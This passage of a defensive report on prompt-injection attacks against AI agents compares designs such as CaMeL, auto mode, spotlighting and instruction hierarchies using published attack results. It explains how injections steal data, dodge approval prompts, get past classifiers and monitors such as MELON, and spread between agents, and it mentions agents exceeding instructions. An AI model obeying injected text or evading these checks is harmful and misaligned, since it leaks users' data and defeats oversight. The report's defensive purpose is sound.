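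| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Alter values that pass through the program | Tasks that nobody can plan in advance |
| Context-minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion | Answers that take account of the user's wording |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that an email and calendar assistant would lose little by planning its actions first, because strangers' emails should rarely decide which actions it takes. The plan does have to be flexible, because a request such as "Tell my regular collaborators I am away next week" means sending an unknown number of messages to people the assistant has not yet identified.

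Planning first gives only partial security. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to answer an email that turns out to be from an attacker. The plan already includes a search and a reply, so hidden instructions in the email can make the assistant retrieve additional sensitive material in the search and encode it in the reply with invisible characters.

Map-reduce suits the morning summary. A separate model reads each new email, with no tools and no view of the rest, so a malicious email can distort only its own entry. If one model read all the mail together, that email could change how the summary describes every other message. The software must then assemble the entries without passing them through another model, which could obey instructions hidden in them.

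### CaMeL step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, built it by combining two of these patterns, dual LLM and code-then-execute.

CaMeL fixes a flaw in the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates the flaw with the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner never reads the notes, so an attacker who has tampered with them cannot add a step to the plan. But the model that reads them may return the attacker's address as Bob's, and the assistant then sends the document to the attacker.

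In the invented firm, an employee might ask the assistant to send the price list to the address in Bob's latest email. CaMeL's trusted planner, called the privileged model, sees this request and descriptions of the available tools, but no email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language, roughly like this:

```
message  = latest_email(sender="Bob")
address  = ask_reader("Find the address Bob gives", message, EmailAddress)
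document = find_file("price list")
send_mail(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. It fetches Bob's email and stores it in the variable `message`, which the planner cannot read. On the second line, it passes the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return something in the form of an email address. An injection in the email can make this model return the wrong address, but it cannot add a line to the program.

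The interpreter also tags every value with where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). These tags are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name. A value computed from other values inherits their history, so `address`, which came from `message`, counts as untrusted.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call based on the tool's name, the arguments and their tags. A policy for `send_mail` might allow the message if the recipient is a known contact or already has permission to read the attachment, and otherwise ask the employee. If the attacker has swapped Bob's address for an unknown one, the interpreter stops at the fourth line.

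Keeping the planner away from untrusted text prevents that text from changing the sequence of actions, and the policies control the data that goes into those actions. Without a policy on `send_mail`, the program above would follow its planned steps and still send the price list to the attacker.

### How much work CaMeL still gets done

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, Slack, banking and travel tools. It has 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attacker goals, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026). Pairing each task with each goal in the same setting gives 949 attack tests. Researchers report the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes and the share of attacks that succeed.

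Narisetty and colleagues report that, in CaMeL's published results with OpenAI's o3 model, it solved 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the same agent without a defence. None of the injections that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens, and deployers pay roughly by the token. The drop in tasks solved was much larger with the older GPT-4o. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) cites CaMeL's published figure of 53.6%, compared with 83.0% for an undefended agent in the paper's own run. Attacks succeeded 57.7% of the time without a defence and never with CaMeL.

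Later researchers have found various costs:

- *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL's released code through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The adapter may explain part of the drop from the published results.
- Peters-Gill and colleagues used a different benchmark, in which several agents share professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks solved by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.
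- Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it solved.
- In its own evaluation, *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that filter text or adjust the prompt.

A deployer who compares such figures should check whether the policies were on. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched them off because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary. Their numbers therefore measure the downside of fixing the plan in advance but not of checking the data, which is what protects Bob's document.

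The loss of usefulness also depends on the task. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested only the split between a planner and a reader, without CaMeL's interpreter, on a small model that summarised web pages. None of 210 attacks leaked the secret, because the reader never had it, and nine of ten summaries of clean pages were useful. Summarising is a favourable case because the plan does not depend on what the page says.

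A score of zero successful attacks on AgentDojo is weaker evidence than it looks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues consider the benchmark's attacks weak, and GPT-5.5 without CaMeL resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of it. Narisetty and colleagues add that researchers have mostly tested systems like CaMeL against attacks written before the defence existed, rather than against attackers who study the defence and adapt to it. The better reason to trust CaMeL is that its structure makes certain attacks impossible, provided the interpreter and the policies are correct.

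### Where CaMeL's protection ends

Debenedetti and colleagues write that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection. Somebody has to write and maintain its policies, and users who must approve too many exceptions will stop reading the requests. Narisetty and colleagues note that the CaMeL paper also demonstrates side channels (indirect ways for information to leak) in the system.

Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data. A program can reveal a secret through a step that it skips. For example, a program might change a variable only when an account balance is low. If the variable stays the same, anyone who sees it learns that the balance is high, but CaMeL has not marked the variable as secret because it adds that mark only when the change happens. Another gap is outside the interpreter, in a loop that retries a program after a policy has blocked it. Whether the policy blocked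 an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. Outsiders do not write CaMeL's programs, so exploiting either gap should require a program that already has the vulnerable structure. The researchers built an alternative and used a computer to prove that its tracking is sound, but 2 of the 1,296 attacks on it in the banking tests still succeeded.

CaMeL also applies its policies to one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose rule is that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without approval. CaMeL can block the disconnection, but only at the end of a long investigation that has already used time and tokens. And it cannot naturally express a rule such as "resolve or escalate every incident before finishing". Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program against such rules before running it,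 and returns any violation to the planner for repair. Because it has to approximate loops, it may reject some safe programs.

A more serious problem appears when agents call other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent correctly treated the summary as untrusted data, but then pasted it into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

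Their repair gives the agents separate channels for instructions and for data. The interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instruction channel, and data keeps its tags as it passes through the other. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and never with the repair. For the two strongest models, the repair reduced the share of tasks completed on the benchmark of professional work by less than one further percentage point.

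Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect this way, because they normally need to see each screen before choosing the next click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write branches in advance for whatever the screen might show. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without this protection, the protected version completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five. It used 1.88 times as many tokens.

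The attacker could still choose among the planned branches. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a routine for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. A policy could not easily stop this, because a click at a given point on the screen has no fixed meaning. Two extra checks, one comparing the screen with the page's code and the other asking a second model, did not stop every attack of this kind.

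### Narrow credentials, sandboxes and outbound allow-lists

Rebuilding an agent around CaMeL is a large job, and a deployer who bought the product usually cannot do it. The measures in this section work from outside the agent.

A credential proves to another system that the agent may use it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential gets an agent into a system but does not establish which actions it is authorised to take. The firm's assistant should therefore have one credential that can read mail and another that can send it, and the software should supply the second only for tasks that need it. Limiting the agent to its user's access is a sensible minimum, since it stops an employee from using the assistant to read a colleague's files. It does not stop an injection, because the attacker wants the employee's own access.

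Rules on individual tool calls can narrow the agent's powers further. Progent checks every call against such rules and can sit in front of an existing agent without changing it. In the *SecureClaw* comparison, it completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks, twice as many as CaMeL, but let through at least 20 of the 629 attacks. Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent with prompts written to get around it, and these succeeded no more often than ordinary attacks, which succeeded 4.2% of the time. They used only one small model and one handwritten attack template, so a more determined attacker might do better.

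A sandbox is a closed environment in which a program can run without reaching the rest of the machine or network. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend one, with only the connections the task needs, for any agent that runs code it has written. A sandbox protects only what is outside it, so an agent analysing a confidential database inside one can still return confidential data in its results. Meta similarly suggests that agents browse the web in a restricted browser where the user is not already logged in to anything.

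An outbound allow-list names the destinations that a system may contact, and the network blocks the rest. The Claude Code flaws show that the list has to cover every kind of traffic, including the domain lookups that carried data out through ping and similar commands. It should also leave out any site where strangers can collect what visitors send, as they could on huggingface.co. Meta's additional precaution is to let an agent visit only addresses that a trusted source has returned, not ones the agent has composed, because an attacker can hide stolen data in a composed address. OpenAI's coding agent Codex lets developers restrict both the domains and the types of web request. Limiting it to requests that only fetch pages is not enough, since the address of a fetched page can also carry data.

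### Why approval prompts fail

A person who checks every consequential action could in principle stop most of these attacks, but they would have to spot a rare attack in a constant stream of approval requests. Suppose the firm's assistant drafts 2,000 outgoing emails a day and employees must approve each one. With an attack every other day, they would review about 4,000 legitimate drafts for every malicious one, even if every attack produced a draft. Willison points out that careful people also make mistakes, and mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

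The reviewer often could not spot the attack anyway. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that most people cannot judge a technical command, and that an attacker can make a harmful one look innocent. A draft email may hold stolen data in invisible characters. Reviewing by voice, on a phone or a watch, is harder still. A hijacked coding agent can also avoid the approval prompt by mentioning a malicious package in the code and waiting for the programmer to install it when the program fails.

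Approval works better when the software asks rarely and shows the right facts. CaMeL's policies can let routine messages through and interrupt the user only about an unfamiliar recipient. Ordinary software should generate the approval request and show the actual recipient, the attached files and the source of each, rather than the model's description of what it is about to do. The user's answer must arrive through a channel that incoming mail cannot imitate, or an attacker can forge the approval.

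Some products are moving away from frequent permission prompts. Willison reported that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on three of its subscription plans. In this mode, Claude Code asks for permission less often. Meta is researching whether oversight agents could take over the approvals that its Rule of Two requires. An oversight agent is also a model, so an attacker may be able to fool it. It would make attacks less likely to succeed but would not put a firm limit on the harm.

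### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that blocks many of the routes by which a hijacked system could send data out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for enterprise, education and healthcare plans, along with warning labels on risky features. On 4 June the company began extending it to personal accounts and small-business plans. At launch, OpenAI intended it for people such as executives and security teams, and said most users did not need it.

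With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages. Requests for these copies never leave OpenAI's network, so they cannot carry data to an attacker's server as a live request could. ChatGPT also no longer shows images from the web or downloads files for analysis. Deep research and agent mode are off, and code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, cannot connect to the network. Lockdown Mode therefore restricts the external communication part of the trifecta but leaves the private data and untrusted content in place.

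OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists what remains exposed when the setting is on. An injection in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still distort an answer. The setting does not affect network access in Codex. On personal accounts, it blocks connected apps from live access and from making changes where either would conflict with its protections. In organisation-managed workspaces, it does not automatically disable every app. The administrator decides which apps to allow, and therefore whether data can still get out through them.

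OpenAI advises administrators making that decision to avoid any action that changes something in an app unless they are confident that only trusted people can see the result. For example, adding a note to a private project may be acceptable, but editing a page that outsiders can read would give an attacker somewhere to collect data. Users on personal and small-business accounts can switch Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, so it protects them only while they leave it on. OpenAI does not guarantee that the mode prevents exfiltration.

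### The email assistant, measure by measure

The firm is concerned about four harms. An injection could make the assistant send a private file to an outsider, send a colleague a false message in an employee's name, delete or hide mail, or produce a misleading summary. The table assumes that the assistant's window loads no remote images and shows no clickable links, since either could leak data regardless of what the mail server does.

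| Measure | Private file sent out | False message to a colleague | Mail deleted or hidden | Misleading summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail server refuses the assistant's messages to outside addresses | Removed | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Credential that cannot delete or move mail | Remains | Remains | Removed | Remains |
| No file search, sending or mailbox changes while outside mail is in the context | Removed | Removed | Removed | Remains |
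| A separate model, without tools, for each incoming email | Removed for summaries | Removed for summaries | Removed for summaries | Limited to that email |
| CaMeL with policies on sending and deleting | Removed where the policy is right | Unplanned messages removed; altered wording remains | Removed where the policy is right | Remains |
| Employee approves each outgoing message | Reduced | Reduced | Remains | Remains |

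The firm can use the strict version for reading and summarising. It gives each email to a separate model without tools and fetches the mail with a read-only credential. Employees lose very little, because summarising requires neither the file search nor the "send" button.

Replies to customers are harder to secure because the assistant must read outside mail, use private files and send a message out. An allow-list that permits replies only to the original sender is not safe, because in an email attack the original sender is the attacker. The policy must also restrict what the assistant can send. It could let the assistant send a customer the files that already list that customer as a permitted reader, and require an employee to approve anything else. That works only if the firm's files list their permitted readers, and many firms would have to create those lists first.

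No measure in the table prevents the misleading summary, because a summary of an email has to depend on the email's content. Before paying an invoice based on a summary, a person should open the original message and confirm the account number with the supplier by calling a phone number that did not come from the email.

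## Making injections succeed less often

Containment cannot stop an injection from slanting a summary, and some jobs require an agent to read outside mail, open private files and send messages in the same session, so developers also want the model to obey fewer injections. Model-level defences include marking untrusted text, training the model to discount it, scanning it on arrival, and checking the agent's actions before they run. Published attack success rates against these defences range from zero to 100%, and much of the difference comes from how hard the testers tried.

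### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting helps a model tell which words in its prompt came from outside. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions developed at Microsoft. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the untrusted text. Datamarking repeats a symbol throughout the text, for example in place of every space. Encoding converts the whole text into another format, such as base64, that a capable model can still read. In all three, the developer explains the marking in the instructions and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

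The Microsoft team tested these on 1,000 documents, each with a simple injection that told the model to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, delimiters cut the attack success rate from about 60% to about 30%, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did no measurable harm on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at its tasks, but GPT-4 still performed well with it.

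Hines and colleagues assumed that attackers would eventually learn the developer's prompt, so they advised against relying on delimiters, which an attacker could then type. Datamarking that only replaces spaces leaves text without spaces unmarked, so they recommended placing marks at random positions. They also recommended choosing a new marker for each call. An attacker has a 1/*N*ᵏ chance of guessing a marker of *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*. This makes the marker hard to forge, but the model can still obey instructions in correctly marked text.

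They also said they did not clearly understand why spotlighting works. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that its version, which inserts a mark every eight characters, worked mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens. Google therefore expected it to work poorly in some languages.

### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared existing models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposed training them to defer to more trusted sources. OpenAI now ranks the model's provider first, then the developer, the user, and finally the results of tool calls, which include incoming mail. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule precisely. Let *B*₀ be all possible responses, and let *Cᵢ* be the responses that satisfy the instructions from the source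 at rank *i*. Working down from the top rank:

*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ ∩ *Cᵢ* if the two sets overlap, and *Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ if they do not.

The model therefore follows a lower-ranked instruction only when doing so does not break a higher-ranked one. If the developer has told it to keep a PIN secret, an email asking for the PIN has no effect. But the rule applies only when instructions conflict. If an employee asks for a summary and an email asks the model to forward a contract, the model can do both, so the rule does not prevent the forwarding. Something else has to forbid it, such as a standing instruction from the developer never to act on requests in emails.

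To teach GPT-5-Mini the ranking, Guo and colleagues gave it simple tasks with rules that a short program could check. A second model wrote lower-ranked messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break a rule, then tested and revised them. Training rewarded GPT-5-Mini for following the rule. Some tasks only looked forbidden, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything.

Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the model and refine their attempts. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it. When a second copy of the model also checked each response, they succeeded on 7.1%. The tasks tested rules in a conversation, so the rates could be different for an agent that handles mail. The training also slightly lowered the model's user preference score. When the researchers trained an attacking model against the finished version, the attacking model's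 success rate climbed gradually.

Ranking also depends on the surrounding software labelling every piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that models learn to give privileged text more influence, so text that is labelled privileged by mistake or forgery gains that influence too. Ye and colleagues showed that even when the labels are correct, text that sounds privileged can confuse the model.

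### Training on structured inputs

*StruQ* (2024) separates the prompt from the data before either reaches the model. A front-end program marks the two parts with reserved delimiters and strips any copies of those delimiters from the data. The developer then trains the model on examples where the data contains an instruction and the correct response ignores it.

*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the reserved delimiters but trains the model on pairs of answers. In one example, the real instruction asks for a Python function that tests for prime numbers, and the data also contains a question about dinosaurs. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is about dinosaurs. Direct preference optimisation, a standard training method, makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. A program can produce these examples by joining pieces of existing datasets, so nobody has to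 label them. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) adapts this training for agents. It varies where the injection appears, and it uses the model's own answers as examples so that training changes less of the model's other behaviour.

According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), StruQ and SecAlign cut the success rate of handwritten attacks to nearly zero, and SecAlign did the same for attacks from a standard optimisation program. The paper also describes attacks, designed around the model's architecture, that broke defences of this kind. These attacks need the model's weights, which anyone can download for an open-weight model.

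### Scanning text and checking actions

An input classifier is a separate model that scores how likely incoming text is to contain an injection. The software blocks the text if the score passes a threshold. Classifiers are popular because developers can add them without changing the main model. But many injections look like ordinary office messages, such as a reminder to delete an old file after moving a meeting, so lowering the threshold to catch more attacks also blocks more legitimate messages.

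An action check comes later and examines what the agent is about to do. Checks that apply fixed rules, such as CaMeL's policies, are a form of containment. Other checks use a model to judge whether the action fits the user's request, so they can be wrong. A system called MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the untrusted text.

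### Anthropic's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode combines an input classifier with an action check, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. When Claude reads a file, a web page or the output of a command, the classifier scans the text for signs of an injection. If it finds any, it adds a warning to Claude's context and lets the text through.

When Claude then proposes an action, the software immediately allows it if the action only reads something or edits a file inside the project, since programmers can review such edits later. Most other actions go to a classifier, which is also a Claude model. The classifier sees the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but the software removes everything else Claude has read, as well as Claude's explanations. A malicious web page therefore cannot give the classifier instructions directly, and a hijacked Claude cannot give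 it reasons to allow an action.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking, then reasons at more length about anything it flagged. If it still blocks the action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts a person to take over.

The second stage makes auto mode block fewer ordinary actions but miss more dangerous ones. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 actions from ordinary staff use, while the full process blocked 0.4%. But the full process missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, up from 1.8% with the first stage alone. Among 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action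 as one the user had approved. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a significantly higher miss rate, partly because file edits skip the classifier.

People do worse than this when they approve commands by habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study where 1,053 paid testers each got one clearly dangerous command among their approval requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them.

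The article's evidence on prompt injection is harder to interpret. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the attackers had tuned their attacks on a different model, Claude Opus 4.7. Only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the newer Claude models without auto mode, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The results for OpenAI's Codex show the effect of an action check more clearly. The same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic review switched on.

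Less than three weeks after the article, Rehberger published an attack that ran hostile code despite auto mode. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley) reports that it worked in three of five runs, and that two versions of a variant worked in three and four of five. The attacker had arranged the files so that an ordinary command ran the hostile code, and each step looked reasonable by itself. Willison (2026) accepted a reader's correction that this was not classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed an instruction from the attacker's website. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious process and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the clean-up. The result does not contradict the zero from Trajectory Labs, whose scenarios did not include this attack. Both Rehberger and Willison concluded that unattended agents still need a sandbox.

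### "The Attacker Moves Second"

The most influential test of model-level defences is by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a collaboration that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaking:

- **Prompting:** spotlighting, prompt sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text), and RPO, a jailbreak defence that adds an optimised prompt.
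- **Training:** StruQ, Meta-SecAlign, and Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks.
- **Input classifiers:** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- **Hidden tests:** MELON and Data Sentinel. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails.

The attackers all adapted to each defence by repeatedly proposing attacks, scoring the results and revising the best candidates. The gradient method used the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change, and was unreliable. The reinforcement learning method trained a model to attack the defence, using the scores as feedback. The search method kept a pool of attacks and had a language model rewrite the promising ones, with up to 800 queries per scenario. More than 500 people also attacked the defences, competing for $20,000 in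 prizes.

The table gives results for the search method on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tools. The first two columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
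|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The other defences did no better. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%, and the search raised it to 96%. Reinforcement learning defeated StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case tested, and the two jailbreak defences failed at least 96% of the time. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%.

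These percentages count a scenario as broken if any attempt worked, so they don't show how likely a single malicious email is to succeed. In the human competition, between 0% and 2.4% of individual submissions succeeded against MELON, depending on the model. The search also had access to the classifiers' confidence scores, which an outsider writing to the invented firm would not have. The paper describes its spotlighting as using delimiters, the version that Hines and colleagues had advised against, so its results don't show how well randomised datamarking or encoding would have resisted the attacks.

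Nasr and colleagues set out to test only whether a well-resourced attacker could break each defence, not how much effort it would take. They left out designs such as CaMeL because these fix the plan in advance, which makes most of the attacks impossible.

### Why the original tests looked better

Most developers had tested their defences on fixed lists of attacks from earlier papers. Some had also trained their defences on such attacks, so a good score might show only that the defence recognised familiar ones. Others had used automated attackers, but these were general-purpose, had small budgets and were given no information about the defence.

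The results for GPT-5 Mini show how misleading a fixed test can be. The benchmark's standard attack never succeeded against this model, even with no defence, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer who added a useless filter to the model and ran only the standard attack could have reported that the filter stopped every injection.

The successful attacks used no new techniques. One common attack presented the attacker's task as a routine step the assistant had to complete before doing what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does not help against this, because the attacker's task appears to serve that request. Attackers defeated MELON by injecting an instruction to take the harmful action only when the agent was not summarising.

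Automated scoring can also make a defence look weaker than it is. In tests against StruQ, the attacking model learned to earn high scores by repeating a word many times, which was not evidence that the defence had failed. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### What changed in 2026

The main finding has held up in newer tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that aimed to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for secrets that a program can detect, but a program has no similar way to detect a slanted summary.

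In *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and several defending models together. In each round, the attacker edits one piece of untrusted content, such as an email, tests it on a defender and revises it. Training rewards the attacker if the injection works and the defender if it resists and still finishes its task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks, so the defenders do not just memorise a fixed list.

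OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In scenarios kept out of that training, GPT-Red succeeded against the model less than 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved". The 4% figure comes from the same attacker used in training, and GPT-5.6 Sol with full access did much worse against Trajectory Labs' attacks.

In November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a stronger attacker in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). The attacker's 16 agents shared notes and a budget of 320 queries per scenario. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of 100 scenarios over the first 150 queries and in 66% over the full budget. Three open-weight models resisted in only 1%. Weaker attacking models had broken almost none of Gemini 4 Argon's scenarios within 150 queries, so a model that scores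 well today may do worse against the next generation of attackers.

The Google test was harsh because the researchers switched off all defences outside the Gemini models. It was also narrow, because the attacker's goals were mostly harmless actions unrelated to the task, and a model may be less wary of these than of an obvious theft.

Kurakin and colleagues also ran a smaller test on the 80 AgentDojo scenarios that Nasr and colleagues had used. Gemini 3.6 Flash, with its outside defences on, failed in six of them within 25 queries. In 2025, the search needed a median of 22 queries to break Gemini 2.5 Pro behind Model Armor, which means it broke about 36 of the 80 within 22 queries. The comparison is rough because the attackers were different, but it suggests progress on this benchmark. Without outside defences, however, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in only 1% of the new scenarios when the attacker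 used its full budget.

### Blocking known phrases

The simplest filter searches incoming text for phrases that have appeared in attacks. It gives little protection, because an attacker can reword the request or switch languages, and it also flags text that only discusses attacks. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched a month of text on GitHub for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After they removed the output of review tools and text by project owners, 116 of the remaining 123 matches were false alarms. The largest groups of false alarms were ordinary English and security reports that quoted attacks.

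*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a detector that scores ten per cent better on a fixed benchmark is usually no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. It recommends basing detection on signals that attackers cannot easily control, such as where the text came from.

A quick block is still worth deploying when attackers are already using a particular text and the developer needs time to repair the software. It works best when it removes something that legitimate content rarely needs. Nakibly and Babo found 43 attacks in GitHub issues, pull requests and comments. The attacks were in hidden comments, which the website does not display but an agent reading the raw text receives. In offline tests, one small model carried out 19% of the attacks. When the researchers removed the hidden comments, none of the five models they tested carried out any. An attacker can move the instructions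 into visible text, but then the project's maintainers may notice them.

Even this block can disrupt legitimate work, because some projects use hidden comments to coordinate their own agents. Before deploying such a block, a developer should test it on ordinary traffic to see what it would break, and set a date to review it.

### How much these defences are worth

Sceptics argue that an attacker needs only one success and can prepare for it. Someone who wants the invented firm's contracts can buy the same email assistant, practise on a private account and send the firm only the attack that works. If the product behaves similarly for other customers, the attacker can reuse the attack on them. An attacker who needs 300 attempts to defeat a defence therefore needs only some computing time, which may be trivial compared with the value of the files. Nasr and colleagues similarly say that a defence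 should not count as secure if an attacker can defeat it with a day on a cluster of ordinary processors.

Supporters reply that many attackers will not make this effort. Nasr and colleagues themselves say detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. In Guo and colleagues' human test, training cut the success rate per attempt from 1.5% to 0.4%, so attackers needed nearly four times as many tries for each success. Attackers who cannot practise privately must also make those tries against the real system, where someone may notice them.

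If the invented firm's 180 attacks a year each have a 20% chance of succeeding, and a defence cuts this to 1%, expected successes fall from 36 a year to about two. This is a large benefit, but if the attacks are independent, the firm still has an 84% chance of at least one success in the year. A determined attacker who practised beforehand would succeed more than 1% of the time.

Model-level defences are therefore worth having against harms that the firm can tolerate occasionally, such as a poor summary that someone corrects. For a harm that it cannot accept even once, such as the loss of its customer files, the firm should rely on containment and treat model-level defences as an extra precaution.

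### What a developer may truthfully claim

A test can show only that particular attackers failed under particular conditions, so a developer should not say that a model-level defence "prevents" prompt injection or makes a product "immune". According to Willison, Anthropic's Cat Wu said of auto mode in July 2026 that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". In an August article, Anthropic wrote more cautiously that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

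A developer can fairly claim that a defence "reduces the risk" if they have run the same attacks with and without it. The developer should also say how many ordinary tasks the defence blocks, since the classifiers in the 2025 study sometimes stopped almost half of the work.

A specific claim about resistance to prompt injection needs to state the product version and date, the number of scenarios and attempts, whether the attackers could adapt to the defence, and which other safeguards were on. For example, Google could truthfully say that Gemini 4 Argon, without outside defences, resisted 150 adaptive queries in 87 of 100 test scenarios. That result would not apply to later versions of the model.

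The limits of a security claim should be easy to see. *StruQ* described its models as "secure against a wide class of adaptive and non-adaptive human-crafted prompt injections". A deployer could easily have read this as a general promise, but it covered only human-crafted injections, and an automated attacker later succeeded every time.

Developers should list containment measures separately from these statistical claims. If the assistant cannot send mail outside the firm, the developer can say so without giving a success rate, and a deployer can check this by submitting the tool call manually.

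## Measuring the remaining risk and deciding whether to deploy

The risk that remains after the invented firm has chosen all its defences is called the residual risk, and the firm has to decide whether it can accept it. Developers publish attack success rates, usually in a system card, the report on safety tests that accompanies a new model. These rates vary so much with the test that the firm can't simply use one as its measure of residual risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, gives single-attempt success rates of both 0.4% and 91% for an older model, Claude Opus 5.

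### One attempt and many attempts

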